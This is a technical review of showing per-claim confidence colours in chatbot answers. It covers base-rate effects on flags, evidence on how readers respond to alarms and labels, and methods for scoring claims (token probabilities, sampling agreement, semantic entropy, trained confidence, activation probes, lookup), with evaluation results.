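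The ranking of claims stays reliable only if overconfidence affects them all in much the same way. Often it doesn't, because, as Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge, scores based on self-agreement are highest for falsehoods that the model repeats every time. If one of the six claims at 0.99 is such an error, checking only the two doubtful claims takes 27 minutes on average, including the time lost to missed errors, compared with 20 minutes for checking everything. The scores would still be useful if this happened in one answer out of ten, because checking by score would then take 9.2 minutes on average, less than half the time needed to check everything, although readers couldn't tell from the colours which answer contained the error.

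### Why red means less as models improve

Many displays reduce the score to a flag, showing doubtful claims in red and leaving the rest unmarked. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong claims and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. How often its flags are right depends on the share of claims that are wrong, called the base rate. The table applies this detector to 1,000 claims from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one.

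| | 20% of claims wrong | 2% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| True claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by eight in each case (80% ÷ 10%), but the better model makes so few errors that six out of seven of its red claims are true.

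Whether those flags are still worth following depends on how much time an error wastes. If a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 20, a claim is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. A flag that is right 14% of the time is just above that threshold. Compared with the best policy without flags, checking the flagged claims saves 720 minutes per 1,000 claims from the weak model but only 92 minutes from the strong one. If an error wastes only 10 minutes, the strong model's flags aren't worth following.

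To keep 67% of its flags correct on the strong model, the detector would still have to catch 80% of false claims while flagging only 0.8% of true ones. That will be hard if the errors left in better models are mostly ones the model repeats consistently. A calibrated score does better than a fixed flag here, since most claims from a strong model would score close to 1 and few would turn red. But scores tuned on an older model would be too pessimistic unless the developer retuned them.

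### Will people keep checking red claims?

The calculations so far assume that readers follow the colours. Research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms gives some reason to doubt this. It distinguishes compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on when it is silent). For coloured text, compliance would mean checking the red claims, and reliance accepting the unmarked ones.

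In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no help, and some had a perfect alarm. One group had an alarm that sounded for all 40 faults but also on 32 of the 40 trials with no fault. Another had an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

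False alarms did more harm than missed faults. Students with the over-sensitive alarm took 1.91 seconds on average to report a fault, compared with 0.88 for those whose alarm missed most faults and 0.82 for those with no alarm. They were also worse than the unaided students at telling faults from normal readings. Even while their alarm was silent, which always meant that nothing was wrong, they followed the target less well than students with the perfect alarm. False alarms therefore lowered reliance as well as compliance. Each group had only eight students, but the differences were large.

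In that experiment 44% of the alarms were false, but for the strong model in the table above, 86% of the flags would be false. Ignoring a flag is also more tempting than ignoring an alarm, because a chatbot user may need several minutes to check a red claim, while a student could check an alarm by glancing at a gauge.

On the other hand, chatbot users might be slower to lose patience with false alarms. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a reader who doesn't check a red claim won't find out that it was true. Readers who do check will get a skewed impression, because they mostly look up red claims. They will find that many are true and decide that the display marks too many claims red, but they will rarely discover the errors it failed to mark.

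Using several shades can help. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system assessed each container, and the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair it. The students were split into three groups, and each group got 68 alerts, but in different colours.

| Display | Colour | How often the alert was right | Alerts acted on |
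|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with each added colour. They apparently understood that yellow meant less than red, and spent their effort accordingly. But the improvement came from making fewer unnecessary repairs, and they did not miss significantly fewer faults. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students with three colours may have treated yellow as green, in which case a single alarm with a stricter cut-off might have worked as well.

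The students had some advantages over chatbot users. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them how reliable each colour was. A chat product could publish reliability figures for its colours, though few people would read them and the figures would change with every new model.

### What people infer from unmarked text

A display that marks errors may also make readers less careful about everything else. Psychologists use the term complacency for paying too little attention to an automated system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Someone using a chatbot during a busy morning is in much the same position, unlike someone reading one answer closely.

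In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm missed most faults noticed 95% of the faults it missed. They knew that the alarm was unreliable and had the gauge in front of them. Readers of unmarked text have less reason to stay alert, because errors there are rarer, and nothing on the screen reveals them.

Readers may also think a claim is more likely to be true because it has no mark. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect for news headlines. Its 5,271 participants each saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For about half of them, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines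 without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Of the participants asked about unmarked headlines, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

The effect on accuracy ratings was tiny. The effect on sharing, measured in a second experiment, was larger. In that experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and 12 of the 16 false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp. Willingness to share a false headline fell from 29.8% to 16.1% when it was stamped and rose to 36.2% when it was not.

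Pennycook and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that when fact-checkers mark some false headlines, readers can reasonably infer that an unmarked headline is more likely to be true than before. In their first experiment, half of all the headlines were true, compared with 12 of the 18 unmarked ones. Participants could have raised their belief in the unmarked headlines by much more than they did and been right on average. The harm comes mainly from the false headlines that the checkers missed, which gain credibility along with the true ones.

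The same reasoning applies to coloured answers, perhaps more strongly. With the weak model in the earlier table, 80% of all claims are true, compared with 94.7% of unflagged claims. So a reader should trust unmarked claims more than they would in plain text, provided the software scored every claim and left the high-scoring ones unmarked. If it skipped some claims, a missing mark on those is not evidence either way. Because people ask chatbots about things they don't know, they often have less information to judge by than someone judging a political headline, and the missing mark may be their main evidence.

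Marking the true items as well seems to solve the problem. In the second experiment, another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because participants could now tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked. For coloured text, the equivalent is to make high-scoring claims green and leave only unscored text plain. But every "TRUE" stamp was correct, and the stamps raised willingness to share true headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%. Green is likely to make errors more persuasive too when they have high confidence scores.

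Accurate labels can still mislead, because readers take them to mean something else. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people judged posts whose pictures were either AI-generated or made by humans. Some participants saw labels on the AI-generated pictures. The labels gave no information about whether the accompanying claims were true, but people treated them as warnings. Those who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures, but they also doubted more of the true ones and believed more of the false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false. Readers could make the same mistake with a colour that stands for self-agreement, since they will probably take green to mean true.

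### Judging an answer by what its readers predict

Readers can misread an accurate score, so testing the scores alone isn't enough. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing the reader's beliefs instead. A person reads a long answer z and later faces a related question x, such as which illness a patient has. The person then makes a forecast f(x, z), which gives each possible reply a probability, such as 20% for one illness and 80% for another. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version of the definition, this means, for example, that when readers give 80% to the reply they think most likely, that reply is correct 80% of the time.

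This definition is useful because people act on their forecasts. A reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from each action, and so choose sensibly between them. Linguistic calibration rules out misjudgements like the one in the overconfident example above, where the reader expected to lose 2 minutes but lost 21.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write answers of this kind. They first had it answer each prompt many times, then used another model to merge the answers into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. After training the model on these paragraphs, they rewarded it based on how well a simulated reader could use its answer to forecast the reply to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct reply. A forecast of 0.9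 for the correct reply scores −0.11, one of 0.5 scores −0.69 and one of 0.05 scores −3.0. The average reward is highest when the forecasts match the true probabilities, so the model can't raise it by overstating its confidence.

Both simulated and human readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's answers than from those of versions trained only to be accurate, and the answers were about as accurate. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities. The model also stated its confidence throughout biographies, which it hadn't trained on. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so any single one can still be badly wrong. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model gave a 75% chance that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and a 90% chance that he had won design awards including "the prestigious Loeb Award", which appears to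 be a prize for business journalism.

Band and colleagues put the confidence in words, but their test would work equally well for colours. A display with perfectly calibrated scores can still fail the test if readers take a green that stands for 0.9 as certainty or assume that plain text is always true. A display will probably also pass for some readers and fail for others, because people interpret "85% confident" so differently. Colours have a particular disadvantage because the reader has to turn a shade back into a probability. Gulacsik notes in *The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making* that research on weather warnings has found that people make better decisions with numerical probabilities, while there is minimal evidence that colour coding makes risk easier to understand.

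Readers in the experiments by Band and colleagues could not look anything up, although colours are mainly supposed to help people decide which claims to check. They made forecasts from the answer alone and were told to ignore what they already knew. To test a coloured display fully, researchers would also need to record which claims people checked and how long they spent checking them.

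## How a probability is obtained for each claim

Software that colours an answer claim by claim has to find the claims and then score each one. The score can come from the probabilities of the words, from asking the model how sure it is, from repeating the question, from extra training, from the model's internal activations, or from looking the claim up. Each method is illustrated below with hypothetical scores for the earlier sentence about Marie Curie, which gives the wrong date of 1901 for her Nobel Prize.

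### Splitting an answer into claims

A language model usually does the splitting, in a separate request. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which concerns answers based on retrieved documents, includes a typical prompt. The prompt tells the model to split a statement joined by "and" if one half could be supported without the other, to keep dates, quantities and negations, and to add no facts. The Curie sentence might become four claims: Curie was Polish, she was a physicist, she won the Nobel Prize, and she won it in 1901.

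A coloured display also needs to know where each claim is in the text, so *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, has the model return the exact words that express each claim. One word can belong to several claims. "Nobel Prize", for instance, is part of the true claim that Curie won it and the false claim that she won it in 1901. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) leaves a word plain if it belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, so only the wrong year, "1901", is highlighted. But if every word of a false claim also belongs to some true claim, none of the false claim is highlighted.

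*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a more careful splitter that handles one sentence at a time. A model first removes anything that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the question and the surrounding text don't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it splits the sentence and adds missing context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Dropping unclear sentences is sensible in a fact-checking tool, but it would leave parts of a coloured answer without a colour.

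Splitting an answer into claims has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which obviously contains two claims but could be cut further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) quotes figures from earlier work showing that one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. Trivial claims are nearly always true, so the share of an answer that turns green depends partly on the splitting method.

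Claims can also lose their context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a splitter extracting "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly mark the claim false.

Adding context solves this but makes claims overlap. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If the album were not a compilation, the claim about its date would be false even if the year were right. Gunjal and Durrett tested two common ways of adding context and estimated that on average 6% of claims could have this problem. At that rate, an answer with 15 claims has about a 60% chance of containing at least one such claim (1 − 0.94¹⁵, if the claims are independent).

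Some claims depend on others. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) includes a solution to an algebra problem in which one step factors an expression as (x + 3)(x − 5) instead of (x − 3)(x + 5). Each later step relies on the one before, so the final answer is also wrong. A scorer that checks only whether each step follows from the last would color the final answer green. The paper's method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar graph to combine the scores of individual steps into one estimate of risk. A display could use such a graph to show the first doubtful step and all the steps that depend on it.

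### Token probabilities

The simplest score multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the claim as it wrote them:

confidence = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ),

where P(xⱼ) is the probability of word j given all the text before it. Suppose the six words "won the Nobel Prize in 1901" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.99, 0.6 and 0.3. The product is 0.07. A model that wrote the correct year with a probability of 0.6 would still score only 0.14, because much of the doubt is about "won", where the model could have written "received", and "in", where it could have written "for".

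A model's probability for a claim is split among the different ways of wording it. If a model is 95% sure of a fact and has ten equally likely ways to word it, each wording gets a probability of 9.5%. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would recover the 95%, but as Lin and colleagues note, a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list, and it is hard to decide which wordings count as paraphrases.

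The product also shrinks with every extra word. The usual correction is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), which removes the penalty for length but reduces the influence of the one word that matters. In the example, the wrong year gets 0.65 and the right one 0.72.

Fadeeva and colleagues deal with the wording directly. They observe that a model choosing its next word may be uncertain about which claim to make, how to phrase it, or what its content should be, and that only uncertainty about content bears on truth. Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to isolate it. For each word, it takes the model's most probable alternatives and computes

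CCP = P(alternatives with the same meaning) ÷ P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning).

A small natural language inference model sorts the alternatives by classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the candidates after "won the Nobel Prize in" were "1901" (0.3), "1903" (0.2), "1911" (0.1) and "Physics" (0.4). "Physics" would start a different claim, so it is excluded, and "1901" scores 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. For "won", the alternative "received" means the same thing, so the score is close to 1. The claim's confidence is the product of its word scores, with words such as "the" and "in" set to 1. This gives about 0.5, compared with 0.07 from plain multiplication. In a biography of Madonna, CCP highlighted a wrong number of awards, while plain multiplication highlighted a true claim.

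Token probabilities require little extra computation because the model has already produced them. CCP adds only the small model's comparisons. But if the model gives the wrong year, "1901", a probability of 0.98, no way of combining the numbers will reveal the error. Once 1901 appears in an answer, the model will probably assign it a high probability when repeating it, so the second mention may look more reliable than the first.

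### Asking the model

A developer can also show the model its claim and ask how likely it is to be right. The model can reply with a percentage, or the developer can ask whether the claim is true or false and read the probabilities of the two replies:

confidence = P("True") ÷ (P("True") + P("False")).

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.56 and "False" 0.24, the confidence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. The percentage method needs only the model's text output, while the true-or-false method also needs token probabilities. Both require the model to read the claims again after writing them, in a single request for all the claims or a separate request for each.

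*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for asking a model how confident it is. Chat models had recently begun to be trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they prefer. The paper showed that this training made the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated, and that asking helped to improve calibration. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.256 using the model's probabilities, 0.234 when it stated a percentage, and 0.065 when it had to give four guesses with a probability for each. The idea of several guesses came from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

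Token probabilities weren't available for many chat models in 2023, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question. They were therefore comparing the confidence a model stated with how often it repeated the same answer. On the same science questions, asking for four guesses only slightly improved how well the scores picked out the answers most likely to be right, raising their measure of this from 0.752 to 0.763.

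Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They put both kinds of question to open models such as Llama 3 and found that the replies were badly calibrated, and that more capable models did no better. One reason they give is that a model trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human confidence, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects.

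Models often state nearly the same confidence for right and wrong claims, as happened in the HILL prototype. This is unsurprising because whatever leads a model to write an answer such as 1901 will often also lead it to rate that answer as correct.

### Sampling several answers

If a model is guessing, its guesses should vary. So software can ask the same question again, say ten times, and count how many of the new answers agree with each claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write the basic score as

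confidence = (1 ÷ m) × Σ P(answer j entails the claim),

where m is the number of new answers and an inference model supplies each probability. The answers need some randomness. At a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token, it repeats the same answer and every claim scores 1.

The score also depends on how we count answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose the claim is that Curie won in 1901, and of ten new answers, three agree, five say 1903 and two give no year. The score is 0.3 if it is the share of all answers that support the claim, 0.5 if it is the share that don't contradict it, and 0.38 if it is the share that support it among those that give a year. Bouchard and colleagues found that the first and strictest method, which counts answers that don't mention a claim against it, separated true claims from false ones best for all five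 models they tested. That makes sense if a detail the model invents in one answer is unlikely to appear in others. But this method also gives low scores to true details that most answers have no reason to mention, such as the street where Curie was born.

#### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid the problem of silence by asking about each claim directly. A model splits the answer into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?" The original model then answers each question three more times. Software groups these replies and the original claim by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other. The semantic entropy is

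H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of replies in each group. If the new replies are "1903", "in 1903" and "1911", the groups have shares of ¼ (for the original 1901), ½ and ¼, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. It would be 0 if all four agreed and 2 if all four differed. Where a claim has several questions, the method averages their entropies.

Entropy measures how much the replies vary, but a reader wants to know whether they support the claim. If all three new replies were 1903, the entropy would fall to 0.81 bits, and the claim would look more reliable even though none of the new replies supported it.

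The method also needs questions with one right answer. Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911, so a model that knows both dates could look uncertain about either. Bouchard and colleagues describe the same problem with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A model asked for her profession might correctly answer "comedian" or "writer". Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but reveals the answer. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and their software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, which caused a false alarm.

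Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Like every method based on repeated answers, it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

#### Graph methods

Graph methods also look at what else the sampled answers contain. Jiang, in *Claim-level Uncertainty Estimation through Graph*, developed an early version, and *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) is the published one. Software splits every sampled answer into claims and merges the duplicates. It then draws a graph in which each answer and each claim is a point, with a line from each claim to every answer that makes it. A claim's score is its closeness to everything else:

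closeness = (N − 1) ÷ (sum of its distances to all other points),

where N is the number of points and a distance is the number of lines on the shortest path.

Suppose four answers all call Curie a physicist, and A, B and C also call her Polish. Only A says she won in 1901, and only D says she was born in Paris. Simple counting scores the last two claims equally, because each appears once. Closeness gives 0.39 to "1901" and 0.35 to "born in Paris", because A shares more claims with the other answers than D does. This helps when some answers are unreliable throughout. It is less helpful when an otherwise accurate answer contains a single error, because the true claims in that answer raise the error's score. Bouchard and colleagues found that graph scores rarely beat simple counting by much.

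### Training the model to report confidence

None of these scores is automatically a calibrated probability. A developer with a set of graded answers can correct the scores, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a number T chosen to fit the grades. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.5 doesn't change. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the claims rank by score.

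Researchers can also use graded answers to train the model itself, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3 on arithmetic. Kapoor and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 examples from a wide range of question sets, each containing a question, the model's answer and a query about whether the answer was correct. Training raised the probability of the right reply to this query, so that the probability of "yes" could serve as the confidence. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and applied a penalty when the model's predictions moved far from the original ones. The average calibration error was 10.8% with this penalty and 29.9% without it. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to do better than simpler methods.

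Once trained, the model needs only a short extra pass to score an answer. Kapoor and colleagues graded whole answers to exam questions, so color-coding each claim would require training data with a grade for each claim.

A trained model may partly learn which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original grades, so that only the questions could predict the grades. The scores were clearly worse than those from normal training, but still surprisingly good. A score that reflected only the question's difficulty would be much the same for every claim in an answer, so a biography of an obscure chemist might be colored amber throughout.

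Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, can also teach it to express confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) changes the reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score answers. Its training data contains preferred and rejected answers, each randomly assigned a high or low stated confidence. The aim is for high confidence to raise the reward for a good answer and lower it for a bad one. But people sometimes prefer wrong answers, and a model trained this way would learn to be confident in them.

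If a grader can tell right from wrong, the reward can depend on truth. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. A suitable reward is

reward = y − (q − y)².

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. With p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1. The first y is necessary because the squared penalty alone would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately answered wrongly and stated a confidence of 0. Band and colleagues used a logarithmic reward with the same property. Applying such a reward to each claim in a long answer requires grading every claim, which is slow and expensive.

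### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes each token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small trained model that uses these numbers to predict a property such as error. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect false names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They chose these entities over whole claims because an entity has a clear beginning and end, but a claim may not be complete until the sentence ends.

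The training data came from long answers by Llama and other open models. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in them and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues treated everything except "supported" as false. For each token, the probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at a layer near the end of the network, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity.

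An entity gets the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of it is wrong. If the model wrote "1901" as the tokens "19" and "01", with scores of 0.1 and 0.8, the year would get 0.8, which is a confidence of 0.2. Scoring a token takes far less computation than generating it, and the score is ready at the same time as the token. Obeso and colleagues got better results by also training LoRA weights inside the model, though this can change what the model writes.

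Making the labels accounts for most of the expense, and some of the labels are wrong. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained on such labels is likely to learn some of the mistakes.

Probes that look for false entities can also miss false relationships between real ones, such as "Marie Curie supervised Albert Einstein's doctorate." Even the best probes caught only about 70% of the false entities in long answers, while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider that too unreliable for a product.

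The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to train it. Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label entities, so their probe's score estimates whether a search would support the entity. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues trained their probe on repeated samples, so its score estimates how much the model's answers would agree with each other. Their probe adds less than 3% delay.

### Looking the claim up

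Software can also search for each claim and have a language model compare it with the results. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* offers three labels: supported, contradicted, and not enough information. A source counts as support only if it matches the claim's entity, relationship, value and time period. A page that dates Curie's physics prize to 1903 would contradict the claim that she won it in 1901.

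Checking claims against sources can catch an error that the model would repeat in every sample. But the check produces a label, such as "supported" or "not enough information", and a display needs a probability. A developer could grade a batch of claims and, if 96% of the supported ones were true, show supported claims as 0.96. This works less well for "not enough information", because that label covers both obscure facts and made-up claims, in proportions that vary by topic.

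Lost context also does the most damage when a system looks claims up. Metropolitansky and Larson start from a sentence that describes Miller as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A splitter might reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect". The system could then find a building designer called John Miller and mark the claim as supported. The colour would be right by accident, and the linked source would be about the wrong person.

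### Access, cost and delay

The table compares the methods for an answer with 25 claims, about the average in the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues. Depending on the method, it assumes either ten sampled answers or one question per claim, answered six times. The figures for the three sampling methods follow from formulas by Bouchard and colleagues, and the others are rough estimates. All figures except the probe's include one request for splitting the answer into claims.

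| Method | What it needs from the model | Extra model requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Stated percentage | Text | 2 to 26 |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | 2 to 26 |
| Counting agreement among samples | Text | 11 |
| Graph of claims and samples | Text | 31 |
| Questions about each claim | Text | 176 |
| Trained confidence | Weights that the developer can train | 2 to 26 |
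| Probe | Activations | 0 |
| Looking the claim up | Text | 26 or more, plus searches |

Some requests take more computation than others. Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much as generating the original one, whereas most of the 176 requests in the question method produce only a short question or reply. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit from more than five samples, and using five instead of ten halves the computation needed for counting. Searching can take more computation than the table indicates. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence may contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model requests.

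#### What outsiders can see

A company that runs its own model can use any of these methods. Anyone else is limited to what the company's interface returns, which can change. GPT-4's interface didn't return output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published in 2024. By then they had also devised a version of semantic entropy that needs only text. Access can be limited even when a model's weights are public. Bouchard and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities for Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, because the service they used to run it didn't return them.

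An outsider can also have a different model do the scoring. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists such proxy models and sampling as the options when only text is available. Some evidence suggests that proxy models work. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, a trained Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B itself did. Obeso and colleagues found that probes lost little accuracy on text from other models. The scoring model has to read the whole answer, which adds some computation. Larger models' answers were also harder for the probes to judge, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to check what a larger one gets right. This could be a serious limitation for anyone using a small open model to colour the answers of a leading closed one.

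#### Colours that arrive late

Chat products show text as the model writes it. A probe can colour each word as it appears, but methods that split the text into claims have to wait at least until the end of a sentence. The software can generate samples at the same time as the original answer, so ten samples needn't take ten times as long as one, but it has to compare them afterwards. A reader may copy "1901" into an essay before it turns red. A product could hold back the text until the scores are ready, but users would have to wait for every answer, including those with no errors.

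#### Tools and hidden reasoning

Many models now reason at length before they answer, often out of the user's sight, which can make the token probabilities in the answer misleading. A model might consider both 1901 and 1903 in its reasoning, settle on 1901, and then write "1901" in the answer with a probability close to 1 because it is only repeating its earlier choice.

Results from Bouchard and colleagues fit this explanation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason by default, the average token probability of a biography had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.03 for both). For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which don't, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.47. These models differ in many other ways, so hidden reasoning may not be the cause of the gap.

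Sampling can avoid the problem if each sample repeats the reasoning from the beginning. If the reasoning takes two minutes, though, ten samples use twenty minutes of computation. Resampling only the final answer uses much less computation, but the samples will mostly agree because they all start from the same conclusion.

Web searches and other tools cause a similar problem. If a model copies "1901" from a faulty web page, it is likely to give the year a high probability, and repeated samples that use the same page will contain the same year. The score then mostly measures how faithfully the model copied the page rather than whether the page is right.

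## How reliable per-claim scores are when tested

Colours help a reader choose what to check only if the wrong claims in an answer tend to score lower than the true ones. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, at Amazon and Northeastern University, tested this in detail for *SPANUQ*. They compared their probe with older methods on answers from five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also paid people to look up 2,000 of the claims. Tests of the leading commercial models are much smaller, and most of them score whole answers rather than individual claims.

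### How SPANUQ was tested

The test used 20,000 prompts. About two-thirds were Google searches and trivia questions, and the rest asked for explanations, biographies or answers to questions chosen for their difficulty. For each prompt, the model wrote one main answer and then 20 more with random variation. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, split the main answer into claims (about 16 on average) and judged whether each extra answer supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim.

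Each claim's label is its uncertainty, the share of contradictions among the extra answers that take a position on the claim. About 62% of the labels were below 0.1 and 18% were above 0.9, so for most claims, either nearly all of those answers agreed with the claim or nearly all contradicted it.

Labelling one model's answers took about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 in Claude fees. The probe learns to predict the labels from the main answer alone. It reads the activations of three neighbouring layers, marks where each claim begins and ends, and estimates the claim's uncertainty. On Qwen3-14B, the probe found 97% of the claims that Claude had marked. Of the spans the probe marked, 86% matched one of Claude's, counting a 30% overlap as a match.

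The table gives the AUROC of the probe and some alternatives. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Method | Unit that gets a score | Qwen3-14B | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPANUQ probe | Claim | 0.939 | 0.908–0.944 |
| Simpler probe, told where the claims are | Claim | 0.881 | 0.863–0.893 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | Whole answer | 0.808 | 0.782–0.816 |
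| Token entropy | Claim | 0.603 | 0.569–0.603 |
| Stated percentage | Whole answer | 0.593 | 0.498–0.598 |
| Probability of "True" | Whole answer | 0.526 | 0.505–0.546 |

This comparison favors the probe because it counts a claim as wrong when the claim's label is 0.5 or more, and the probe was trained on the same kind of label. A stated percentage, by contrast, is supposed to predict whether an answer is true. An AUROC of 0.939 means the probe is very good at predicting whether the model would contradict itself.

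The methods that give one score to a whole answer have another disadvantage, because the researchers had to copy that score to every claim in the answer. If half of all answers had no errors and 40% of the claims in the other half were wrong, a perfect whole-answer score would rank every error-free answer above every flawed one. But the true claims in a flawed answer would get the same score as the false ones, so the AUROC for claims would be only 0.81. Agreement among samples, at 0.808, may therefore be close to the best a whole-answer score could achieve.

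The other two whole-answer methods did poorly even at scoring whole answers. When the task was to pick out the answers with a high average uncertainty, the stated percentage reached an AUROC of 0.641 and the probability of "True" reached 0.552, compared with 0.908 for agreement among samples. Qwen3-14B predicted "True" for 93.8% of claims, which leaves little to rank them by. The model stated only one percentage for each answer, so the test doesn't show how well it would do if asked for one per claim.

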